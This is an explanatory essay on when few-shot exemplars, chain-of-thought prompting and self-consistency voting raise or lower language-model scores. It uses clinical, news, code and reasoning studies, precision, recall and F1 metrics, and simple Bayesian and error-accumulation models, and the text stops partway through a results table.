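# When Added Prompt Structure Hurts: Few-Shot, Chain-of-Thought and Self-Consistency Prompting in the Evaluation of Language Models

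## What the three prompting methods are and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, such as a question with instructions, and reads the answer from the text it returns. The wording of the prompt affects how good the answer is, so people who test models often add structure to the prompt. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks for written intermediate steps before the answer. Self-consistency runs a CoT prompt several times and keeps the most common answer. These methods have raised scores on many tests, but on other tasks, or with other models, they have had no effect or lowered the score.

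In a hospital study, *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models*, Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026) deleted the radiologist's verdict on how the tumour was responding to treatment from 142 radiology reports on patients with solid tumours. They then had Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, choose a verdict from five categories: baseline scan, complete response, partial response, stable disease and progressive disease. With a zero-shot prompt, which states the task and gives no solved examples, the model agreed with the radiologist on 72% of the reports. Agreement fell to 65% with five examples per category and rose to 81% with CoT prompting and a vote over five answers.

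The study's design gives only limited support for the conclusion that examples hurt and reasoning helps. The five-example run covered only 117 of the 142 reports because the other 25 had gone into the pool of examples. Removing them also changed the mix of cases, reducing the number of complete responses from six to one. The zero-shot prompt was right on 102 of the 142 reports, so it must have been right on at least 77 of the remaining 117, while the five-example prompt was right on 76. The examples therefore did not help, but it is less clear whether they did harm, since the study's paired significance test found no difference between the two prompts.

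The 81% is even harder to interpret because that run added both written reasoning and voting. Mergen and colleagues report no run with a single reasoned answer, so we can't tell how much of the nine-point gain came from each. The required output also changed from prompt to prompt (a bare label, then structured data, then free text with the label on its last line), and voting required more randomness in generating text.

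They also varied the number of examples. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of error, was 0.716 with no examples, 0.652 with two per category, 0.693 with three, 0.654 with four and 0.696 with five. A tester who tried only zero and five would have missed the low at two. With so few reports, these differences could be chance, since the 95% interval around the zero-shot score (0.641 to 0.789) includes all the other scores. The same model shows a much clearer dip on a different task. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had it sort 200 news articles into four topics, and its F1 fell from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two, then rose to 0.785 with five.

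### From prompt to answer

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Finally, a program called the parser searches the output for a label it recognises. A benchmark score therefore depends on the tokenisation, the decoding method and the parser as well as the network.

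Here is an invented tumour report as a zero-shot prompt:

```
Classify the response as complete response, partial response,
stable disease or progressive disease. Give only the category.

Report: Target lesions total 50 mm at baseline, 30 mm at the
smallest earlier scan, 32 mm now. No new lesions.
Category:
```

The right answer is partial response. In outline, the clinical criteria require a fall of at least 30% from baseline for a partial response, and a rise of at least 20% over the smallest earlier total for progression. Here the total is 36% below baseline and only 7% above its smallest earlier value. The prompt requires a direct answer, so the model has to give the label without writing out any working.

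A few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and the question and puts solved cases between them. Each solved case is an exemplar:

```
Report: Target lesions total 40 mm at baseline, 40 mm at the
smallest earlier scan, 42 mm now. No new lesions.
Category: stable disease

Report: Target lesions total 60 mm at baseline, 35 mm at the
smallest earlier scan, 55 mm now. No new lesions.
Category: progressive disease
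```

A CoT prompt replaces the demand for a bare category with a request for working:

```
Think step by step. Compare the current total with the earlier
ones, then give the category on the last line.
```

The model might now write that 32 mm is 36% below 50 mm, that 2 mm of regrowth is too little to count as progression, and that the category is therefore partial response. The tester can get the same behaviour by writing steps like these into the exemplars, which makes the prompt both few-shot and CoT.

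In self-consistency, the tester sends the CoT prompt several times with sampling switched on. Suppose three of five outputs end in partial response, one ends in stable disease because it compared the new total only with the 30 mm scan, and one ends in progressive disease because it treated any regrowth as progression. The tester discards the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common one, partial response. Voting requires answers from a fixed set because free-form paragraphs almost never match.

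*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-3 to popularize few-shot prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning steps to the exemplars. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) obtained reasoning steps without exemplars by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the majority vote over sampled answers.

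None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this elicitation because the prompt draws out an ability that the trained model already has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also counts tools and repeated attempts as elicitation techniques. Researchers worry that a plain question may not show all that a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes found latent abilities in models long after release.

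In the news experiment, the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, rose from 0.525 with no exemplars to 0.865 with one. A single labelled article is unlikely to have taught the model four news topics. More plausibly, it showed what an answer should look like, which is also how Dwivedi and Soni explain the jump. It is not always this easy to tell whether exemplars teach a model something new or help it use what it already knows. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from its exemplars or recognises one from training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws a similar distinction for fine-tuning, where extra training on a task may bring out an existing ability or teach a new one. Researchers disagree about how far the score under any one prompt measures capability.

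### What "more structure" can mean

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Ask the AI*, describe prompting strategies as a continuum that starts at direct requests and ends at automated systems. That works as a catalogue, but it suggests a single scale from less structure to more, and the results do not line up on one. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Kojima and colleagues measured all four combinations of exemplars and reasoning with one GPT-3 model:

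| | Direct answering | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight exemplars | 33.8% | 93.0% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy far more than adding eight solved problems did. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Exemplars and reasoning are separate settings, and each can help or hurt on its own.

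An effect is non-monotonic when the score changes direction as one setting increases and everything else stays fixed. A score that only falls is monotonic, even though it counts against the method. The change of direction must also be larger than chance would produce. The results establish this for the news series but not for the tumour series.

In few-shot prompting, the setting is the number of exemplars. As exemplars are added, a model's score can fall and then rise, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B on news topics, or rise and then fall. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 to 0.866 with two exemplars and was back at 0.553 with eight. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, call such a decline after the peak over-prompting. Exemplar counts from different papers aren't always comparable, since "two" meant two exemplars in total for the news articles but two per category, or ten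 in total, for the tumour reports.

A tester can also add rules. Stating the 30% threshold might raise accuracy on the tumour question, and adding a long list of exceptions might lower it again. With chain-of-thought prompting, the amount of text before the answer grows. A non-monotonic effect here means that accuracy rises while the extra steps are needed to reach the answer, then falls once further steps introduce more errors than they remove. With self-consistency, the number of sampled answers grows, and the effect would be a vote that becomes more accurate up to some number of samples and less accurate after it.

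Unlike exemplar counts, prompting methods have no natural order, so a dip across methods can depend on how they are listed. The tumour results dip in the middle when listed as zero-shot (72), few-shot (65) and CoT with voting (81), but rise steadily if few-shot is listed first. Such a comparison can show only that one method scored lower than another. The dip across exemplar counts does not have this problem, because two lies between zero and three.

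Prompt length is a poor substitute for any of these quantities. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, deleted pieces of a few-shot prompt as long as the model's output kept the same logical content. Across six models, they could remove an average of 65% of the exemplar text, ranging from 38% to 87% depending on the model and temperature.

### Measures of success

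Suppose a model receives 100 reports, has to say whether the cancer has progressed, and may answer "unknown". The counts are invented:

| True state | Model: progressed | Model: not progressed | Model: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressed | 24 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| Not progressed | 8 | 46 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 32 | 52 | 16 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, here (24 + 46)/100, or 70%. Precision is the share of the model's reports of progression that are correct, here 24/32, or 75%. Recall is the share of true cases of progression that the model finds, here 24/40, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.75 × 0.60/(0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67, and it stays low if either is low.

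An "unknown" is an abstention. The abstention rate here is 16%, and coverage, the share of questions the model answers, is 84%. Accuracy on answered questions is 70/84, or 83%. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, calls this reliable accuracy. A model can score 100% on this measure by answering one easy question and declining the other 99, so the score means little without coverage. *MKA* (2025), a study of abstention across languages, multiplies its accuracy by coverage for this reason.

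These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new prompt forbids the answer "unknown", and the model gets 6 of the 10 undecided progressions right and 3 of the 6 other undecided cases. Accuracy rises from 70% to 79% and recall from 60% to 75%, but precision falls to 73% and accuracy on answered questions falls from 83% to 79%. Whether the new prompt is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

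With more than two categories, each has its own precision, recall and F1, and an average can hide a decline in one of them. In the tumour study, CoT with voting got 13 more reports right than the zero-shot prompt did, yet recall on baseline scans dropped from 27 of 32 to 17 of 32. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, so in the five-example run the single remaining complete response counted as much as 49 partial responses. Mergen and colleagues call their main F1 "micro", a measure that pools the counts from all categories and equals accuracy when every report has one true label and one predicted label. However, their five-example run has an accuracy of 0.650 and a "micro" F1 of 0.696. The 0.696 matches an average of the category F1 scores weighted by category size, which is a different measure.

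Other names are used just as inconsistently. *OpenHuEval* (2025), a Hungarian benchmark, reports an F-score that combines the share of correct answers among all questions with the share among attempted ones. For the invented table, that gives 0.76, against an ordinary F1 of 0.67. Some tests include questions that have no valid answer and measure abstention recall, which *AbstentionBench* (2025) defines as the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same quantity "abstention rate", while *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses that name for all abstentions, right or wrong, and defines abstention recall so that it also penalises wrong answers to answerable questions.

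"Recall" also has the everyday sense of remembering. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines whether reasoning helps a model produce facts it stored during training, which is better called fact retrieval. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) uses "knowledge recall" in this sense and measures it with "Ex-Recall", a score that checks whether a reference answer appears in the phrase that a second model extracts from the output. Adding "think step by step" raised that score by 0.8 points on average over four models and two sets of trivia-style questions. This gain in answering factual questions correctly has no bearing on whether a CoT prompt would find more of the 40 progressions in the table.

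## Worked examples in the prompt: why a few help and more can hurt

### What exemplars supply

A solved example gives the model several kinds of information. In the tumour prompt, it shows what a typical report looks like, that the answer is a category alone, and that "stable disease" is one of the permitted categories. It also pairs one report with its correct category. A conventional classifier learns almost entirely from such pairs, so the pairing might seem to matter most.

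Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the correct labels in the exemplars with labels drawn at random from the permitted set. They placed 16 exemplars before each question, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters and scored each in two ways. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all of them by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most of the benefit of exemplars remained even when every label was wrong. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of its gain from exemplars on multiple-choice questions, although its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

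Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with random sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to produce the label lost 5 to 16 points. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how inputs and labels are formatted together. A few examples can show all of this, which may be why scores improved little beyond eight.

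This result should be generalized cautiously, for two reasons. Several of the set-ups did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, and random labels cannot lower accuracy much when a model is already guessing. The prompts also contained only pairs of input and label. A present-day prompt usually states the task and lists the labels, so its exemplars repeat much of the information in the instruction.

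The prompt-trimming experiment by Alfageeh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their models had to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Most of the ordinary prose in the exemplars could be deleted, and what remained was mostly identifiers, constraint declarations and logical expressions. Llama 3.3 70B gave equivalent output with about 86% of the exemplar text removed, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. But getting the format right is a large part of that task, so the result probably overstates how much of an ordinary exemplar can be deleted.

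### Exemplars as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a theory that fits these findings. To predict the next word of a training document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A few-shot prompt poses a similar problem, because the model has to infer which task the exemplars come from. Its prediction is then an average over the possible tasks:

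```
P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of
                     P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

P(task | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | task) × P(task)
```

P(task) is the prior, the weight that training has given to each task before the model reads the prompt. P(task | prompt) is the posterior, the weight after reading it. (Xie and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum, since there may be a continuum of tasks.)

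Suppose a model starts with even odds between sorting news articles by topic and sorting them by region, and that each exemplar is four times as probable under the first task as under the second. One exemplar raises the weight on sorting by topic from 50% to 80%, two raise it to 94% and three to 98%. If the instruction alone has already raised that weight to 98%, the first exemplar adds only 1.5 points. Exemplars therefore add little when the instruction already makes the task clear. In the formula, exemplars change only the weight on each task, and more weight on the right task doesn't help if the model does that task badly.

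The theory also explains why random labels do so little harm. The inputs are evidence about the task even when the labels are noise, and Xie and colleagues prove that longer exemplars reduce the error for this reason. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the same kind of formula to describe both prompting and direct edits to a model's internal activity.

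On this account, exemplars from the right task should seldom do harm, but Xie and colleagues found that the joins between them can. A biography that begins "Albert Einstein was German" normally goes on to his occupation. In a few-shot prompt, another person's name comes next, which is improbable in ordinary text. Each exemplar therefore adds useful evidence about the task and some misleading evidence from the join. If, for every rival task, the useful evidence outweighs the misleading evidence, the prediction converges on the best possible one as exemplars accumulate. The proof assumes that the training text comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical generators of sequences, and that the model has learned that text perfectly.

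They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. In one configuration, accuracy was lower with a few exemplars than with none, then recovered as they added more. They suggested that the unfamiliar prompt structure distracts the model at first. This 2021 result has the same U shape as the curve for Llama 3.3 70B that Dwivedi and Soni present as a new pattern.

### How extra exemplars do damage

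A model can also pick up a surface feature that happens to go with a label. If both exemplars of progressive disease mention the liver, the model may answer "progressive disease" for the next report that mentions the liver. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, lists of numbers to classify. Its accuracy roughly tracked that of a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives a new case the label of the most similar known cases. Classifying reports this way would produce errors like the one above. The method works as long as similar inputs share a label, but a tumour report can share nearly all its wording with an exemplar and still have a different verdict because one measurement differs.

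The order of the examples and the frequency of each label also matter. Xie and colleagues tested ten sets of four examples on one of their small networks, with each set in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set. A prompt with three examples of stable disease and one of progressive disease suggests that stable disease is the more common label, whether or not that is true of the test reports.

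A third difficulty is that the exemplars can conflict with what the model learned in training. Agarwal and colleagues rotated the labels in a set of financial sentences, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". With few exemplars, accuracy was far lower than with the normal labels, but it nearly reached the same level as the number of exemplars approached 2,000. The model's confidence in its answers fell and then rose as exemplars were added, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a few exemplars may lead the model to use the wrong skill. In the Bayesian account, it takes a lot of evidence to overturn a strong prior for the ordinary meaning of the words.

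Exemplars also take up space in the context window, the largest amount of text a model can process at once, and long ones can leave too little room for the question. Even when everything fits, a model may use the relevant passage less well when there is more text around it. These explanations are hard to tell apart in practice because adding an exemplar usually changes the labels shown, the wording, the order and the length all at once.

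### The best number differs between models

In their news experiment, Dwivedi and Soni gave five models the same instruction, which listed the four categories (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology) and asked for the category name only. They used greedy decoding and cut off every output at 20 tokens. The table gives the macro-F1 of each model by number of exemplars:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
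|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The best number of exemplars was two for Gemini Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B, eight for GPT-4o-mini, and zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. However, the gains for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini improved by 0.052 between zero and eight exemplars (p = 0.12), and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming a gain of about 0.04 would take at least 700 articles. The larger changes, Llama 3.1 8B's gain with two exemplars and Llama 3.3 70B's drops with two, five and eight, were all significant (p <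 0.0001 in each case). Dwivedi and Soni describe Llama 4 Scout's decline as monotonic, but its scores go up and down.

The Bayesian account explains why the one model that did badly without exemplars gained a lot from them, and why the four that did well had little to gain. It doesn't explain why two of those four lost so much. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few exemplars lead Llama 3.3 70B to reason about them instead of naming a category, and that more exemplars return it to short answers, but they did not test this.

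A simpler possibility is that the prompts with the fewest exemplars did not show all the labels. With four categories, a prompt with one, two or three exemplars must leave out at least one, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest in that range. A prompt with five or eight exemplars can include every category. Missing labels can't fully explain the drop, though, since the model was still 0.126 below its zero-shot score at eight exemplars, and Llama 3.1 8B did very well with only one label shown. Dwivedi and Soni average their category scores over all exemplar counts, so it is impossible to check whether the missing categories were the ones whose scores fell.

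They also used one fixed selection of exemplars, grouped by category. The score at "two" therefore comes from one particular pair of articles in one order, and a different pair might have moved the low point or removed it.

The first scores for Llama 3.3 70B were badly wrong because the parser failed to find a label in many of the outputs. It failed on 19.5% of them with no exemplars, 62% with two and 76% with five. At five exemplars, the F1 was 0.256 with this parser and 0.785 with its replacement, which left at most 2% of outputs unread. The fault had exaggerated the decline and put the low point at five exemplars instead of two, but the corrected scores, shown in the table, still show a steep fall.

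The remaining fall may not all reflect the model. Dwivedi and Soni blame the failures on wordy answers, but the one they quote reaches the word "World" only after more than 20 tokens, so their own limit would have cut it off before that word. The original parser, as they print it, would also have found the word in that sentence. The corrected parser accepts the first category name it finds, in upper or lower case. "World" and "business" are ordinary words, so if the model began with an explanation, the parser could have taken a word from it as the answer. The collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at eight exemplars is even harder to interpret, because Dwivedi and Soni attribute it to malformed outputs but give no failure rates for that model.

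Tang and colleagues tested seven models with a much wider range of exemplars, from 0 to 160. The models sorted software requirements into functional (what a program must do) and non-functional (such as how fast or secure it must be). On PURE, the larger of the two collections, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B performed best with about 5 to 20 exemplars and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

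On the finer categories of PROMISE, the other collection, scores for the two Llama models and Gemma fell steeply with more exemplars, while the GPT models' scores held roughly steady and DeepSeek-V3's were still rising between 120 and 160 exemplars. Beyond 80 exemplars, Llama 3.2 3B tended to assign several categories to a single requirement. Mistral 7B's F1 looked steady when weighted by category size, but its macro-F1 rose and fell, so whether it showed over-prompting depended on which average was used.

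Tang and colleagues produced the curves with exemplars chosen for their similarity to each question, mostly by a measure of shared keywords. This worked better than random selection for every model except Llama 3.2 3B. Under this method, the 100th exemplar is generally less relevant than the tenth, so a decline after 20 could come from the exemplars' lower relevance as well as from their number. With 10 to 20 exemplars, Llama 3.1 8B still reached an F1 of 95% on the two-way PROMISE task, one point above a smaller language model that other researchers had trained for that task.

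Tang and colleagues also looked at the conflict between exemplars and prior knowledge. The original PROMISE labels follow an old version of an international standard for software quality, and GPT-4o's average F1 on them was only 76%. When Tang and colleagues relabelled the data to follow the current version, GPT-4o reached 90.5%, and all the models peaked at fewer exemplars than before. The Bayesian account would predict this if the new labels were closer to what the models already knew. But the relabelling also cut the number of categories from 12 to nine and removed some of the ambiguous ones, so the task may have become easier.

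### Damage from two or three exemplars

The decline can start well before a prompt is crowded with examples. Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026) tested 19 openly available models in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*. The models classified 994 medical abstracts by whether each reported a relationship between a given pathogen and a given disease. The study compared prompts with zero, three and six exemplars, except for three biomedical models whose context windows were too small. Its main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (the share of actual negatives that a model correctly rejects).

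Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best models without exemplars, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.75 with three exemplars and 0.79 with six. The share of its outputs that broke the required format rose from 1.1% without exemplars to 10.8% with three and 5.5% with six, which is odd because the exemplars showed the correct format. These format errors do not explain the fall in accuracy, because Khalid and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from the main scores. Counting them as mistakes lowered the three-exemplar result by only one more point.

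With three exemplars, both Llama models moved towards reporting a relationship in nearly every abstract. Llama 3.1 70B's recall rose from 0.96 to 0.98, while its specificity fell from 0.56 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 8B's recall rose from 0.66 to 0.94, and its specificity fell from 0.82 to 0.20. The choice of exemplars may have caused this. Khalid and colleagues took them from the 13% of abstracts that they had marked as showing a significant, non-significant or spurious relationship. Most of the test abstracts were negative and looked different from the exemplars. Khalid and colleagues did not vary the exemplars, so they could not separate the effect of how many they used from the effect of which ones they chose.

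Here too, not every model declined. Mistral Small's score fell steadily, from 0.81 to 0.77 to 0.72, but two models trained to reason at length improved with six exemplars. A second annotator agreed with the first on only 75% of 200 sampled abstracts. With labels this uncertain, differences of a point or two mean little.

In *From Large to Mammoth* (2025), Lin and Mohaisen reported even larger losses when models looked for security flaws in code. They used 280 Java files, half with a known flaw and half with the repaired version, and asked whether each was vulnerable. Their few-shot prompt included one vulnerable and one safe file as examples, and they tested four models on the remaining 278. F1 fell from 58% to 45% for Gemma 7B and from 52% to 32% for Llama 2 70B. The share of vulnerable files found fell from 21% to 2% for Mistral 7B and to zero for Phi-2.

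The models had less skill to lose than these figures suggest. Half the files were vulnerable, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of 67%, higher than any of the models scored even without exemplars. Gemma 7B was right only 46% of the time when it reported a flaw. The exemplars changed how often the models answered "yes" and whether they gave a usable answer, but it is hard to conclude that they damaged a working ability to detect flaws.

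All four models tested on C and C++ had an F1 of zero with exemplars. CodeLlama 7B was wrong on every file, whereas random guessing would have been right on about half. Lin and Mohaisen counted an irrelevant answer as a false alarm if the file was safe and as a missed flaw if it was vulnerable, so a model that never addressed the question would also have been marked wrong on every file.

Prompt length is a likely cause for some of the models. The exemplars were whole source files, and Phi-2 could process only 2,048 tokens and Llama 2 only 4,096. In an earlier test by Lin and Mohaisen, Gemma 7B flagged 38% of the vulnerable files when restricted to 2,048 tokens and 78% when it had 8,192. But Mistral 7B had a window of 32,768 tokens and still lost nearly all its recall, so length can't be the only cause.

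Exemplars had the opposite effect on a few models. Lin and Mohaisen ran a test that used only vulnerable files and asked for the specific flaw. Adding two exemplars raised the share of files that CodeLlama 7B marked as vulnerable from 13% to 34%, and the share for Llama 3 70B from 4% to 20%. Because the test had no safe files, the models may only have become more likely to mark any file as vulnerable. No model correctly named more than one type of flaw.

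*From Large to Mammoth* does not show that exemplars are a bad idea for code in general. For flaws in memory management, *Optimization of Few-Shot Prompting Examples for Vulnerability Detection in Code* found that a single pair of minimal examples worked significantly better than more numerous and more complex ones. A model learns more about the task from two short snippets that isolate the flaw than from two complete files in which the flaw may be a few lines long. The snippets also use less of its context window.

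### Tasks that gained from hundreds of exemplars

In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues got large gains from prompts with hundreds or thousands of exemplars, although the results above suggest keeping prompts short. Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token context window made such long prompts possible. They also avoided a weakness of the news experiment by drawing several random selections of exemplars for each prompt length and averaging the results. Every longer prompt contained all the exemplars of the shorter ones.

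The gains were largest where the model had little information about the task without the exemplars. In translation from English into Bemba, a language with little training text, going from one to 997 exemplars raised the score by 15.3 points on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The gain for Kurdish was 4.5 points. Success on delivery-planning problems rose from 42% to 62%. In sequential parity, an artificial task, the model had to state at each position in a string of 20 binary digits whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Accuracy rose by about 36 points between 16 and 8,192 exemplars. The gain was about 21 points for sorting lists of 64 numbers into two classes and about 18 points for sentiment analysis with replaced labels.

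In most of these tasks, the pairing of input and label carries information that the model can't get elsewhere. For example, the model can't tell from the ordinary meaning of "positive" that it now stands for neutral sentences. Min and colleagues tested familiar tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase, with the usual labels, so their results don't necessarily apply to these tasks. Random labels do little harm only when the model can supply the right ones from its own training. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same thing on competition mathematics, where a long list of unsolved problems worked as well as or better than the same problems with solutions.

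The parity result bears on a dispute about whether exemplars can teach a model a new task. If a model only selects among tasks from its training data, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues, exemplars should not help with a new one. Their small networks failed on five tasks absent from the training data, with up to 64 exemplars. Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to do sequential parity fairly often, and with thousands of exemplars it did better than a small network that Agarwal and colleagues trained from scratch on 20 times as many. Parity problems may have been in Gemini's training data, so this isn't proof that it learned a new task, but it isn't obvious why selection alone would need 8,192 exemplars.

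Even here, some scores rose and then fell. Summaries of news articles from a dataset called XSum improved up to 50 exemplars and then got worse, and the model sometimes invented dates and times, although the exemplar summaries contained nothing similar. Yet adding more XSum exemplars kept improving its summaries on a related dataset, XLSum. On competition mathematics, where the exemplars contained full solutions, accuracy fell beyond about 125 exemplars. The probability the model assigned to the reference solutions did not fall over the same range, so the usual measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal the decline. Agarwal and colleagues write that they do not completely understand why it happens.

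## Asking for written reasoning: which tasks gain and which lose

### Why written steps can help

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, because each token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers. If the model is prompted to answer directly, it has to finish the calculation before it writes anything. This is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, because they may need more consecutive steps than the layers can perform.

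Written reasoning gets around the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model has to keep track of a queue, which numbers join at the back and leave from the front:

```
add 7     ->  7
add 4     ->  7, 4
remove    ->  4
add 9     ->  4, 9
remove    ->  9
```

Each line applies one operation to the line above it, so the model takes five easy steps instead of one hard one. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that CoT lets transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, perform inherently serial computations that they otherwise couldn't.

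If this argument is right, written reasoning should help on tasks with a chain of intermediate results that are easy to write down. There is no similar reason to expect a gain on everyday knowledge questions, where there may be nothing to work out, and Kojima and colleagues' result on CommonsenseQA is consistent with this.

### How the steps can do harm

The same feedback carries mistakes forward. If the model had failed to remove the 7 in the third line above and written "7, 4", it could have done everything else correctly and still ended with "4, 9" instead of "9". Longer reasoning therefore involves a trade-off, because each extra step is another chance for a mistake.

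A toy model makes the trade-off precise. Split a task into N steps, and let each step fail with probability d/N², on the assumption that small steps are much easier than large ones. Let the model also make a slip, such as miscopying a number, with probability s at every step. If any error spoils the answer, then

```
P(correct) = [(1 − d/N²) × (1 − s)]^N
```

With d = 0.8 and s = 0.02, accuracy is 20% with one step, 61% with two, 77% with six, 69% with 16 and 51% with 32. When the error rates per step are small, the best number of steps is roughly the square root of d/s, so a harder task (larger d) needs more steps and a model that slips more often (larger s) needs fewer. If s rises to 0.08, the best number of steps falls to three and peak accuracy to 59%. These numbers are invented, and a real model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. But accuracy will rise and then fall whenever splitting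 the work has diminishing returns and each step carries some fixed risk.

Besides introducing errors in individual steps, written reasoning can hurt in two other ways. A model can often classify something by its resemblance to earlier cases, without a rule that anyone could state. If the prompt asks for reasoning, the model has to write down a rule, which may work less well than the resemblance it would otherwise have used. In a few-shot prompt, the reasoning also adds text between the exemplars and the answer, which may reduce the exemplars' influence.

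Whether CoT pays off depends on how good direct answering was in the first place:

```
P(correct with CoT) = P(sound reasoning)  × P(correct | sound)
                    + P(flawed reasoning) × P(correct | flawed)
```

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time after sound reasoning and 15% of the time after flawed reasoning. If its direct answers are right 20% of the time, CoT matches that accuracy when about 6% of the reasoning is sound. If direct answers are right 60% of the time, about 56% of the reasoning has to be sound.

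### Calculation gains the most

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answering from 110 papers published at three conferences in 2024. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracing a path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Scores across these three groups averaged 56.9 with CoT and 45.5 without it, compared with 56.8 and 56.1 on all other tasks.

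Researchers choose which comparisons to publish, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. CoT raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and up to 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but made little or no difference on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. This result is awkward to use because a tester sometimes has to run the CoT prompt to find out whether an equals sign appears.

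They then separated planning a solution (for example, turning the problem into equations) from carrying it out. CoT helped mainly with carrying it out, as we would expect from the serial-computation argument, but a model did better still when it wrote the plan and handed it to an external solver. They also point out that CoT uses more computation than a direct answer, so a gain of 0.7 points outside mathematics and logic is unimpressive.

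These are averages over the models and tests of 2024. Later work has found much bigger gains on individual serial tasks, and also big losses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, tested models on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. One of their tasks uses a heap, a tree in which no item is larger than the items below it. The model reads a series of insertions and deletions, each of which may force several items to change places, and has to give the final arrangement exactly. Another task uses a trie, which stores words by their shared beginnings. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

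| Task and model | No reasoning requested | "Let's think step by step" | One exemplar with steps | Three exemplars without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap, GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Heap, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
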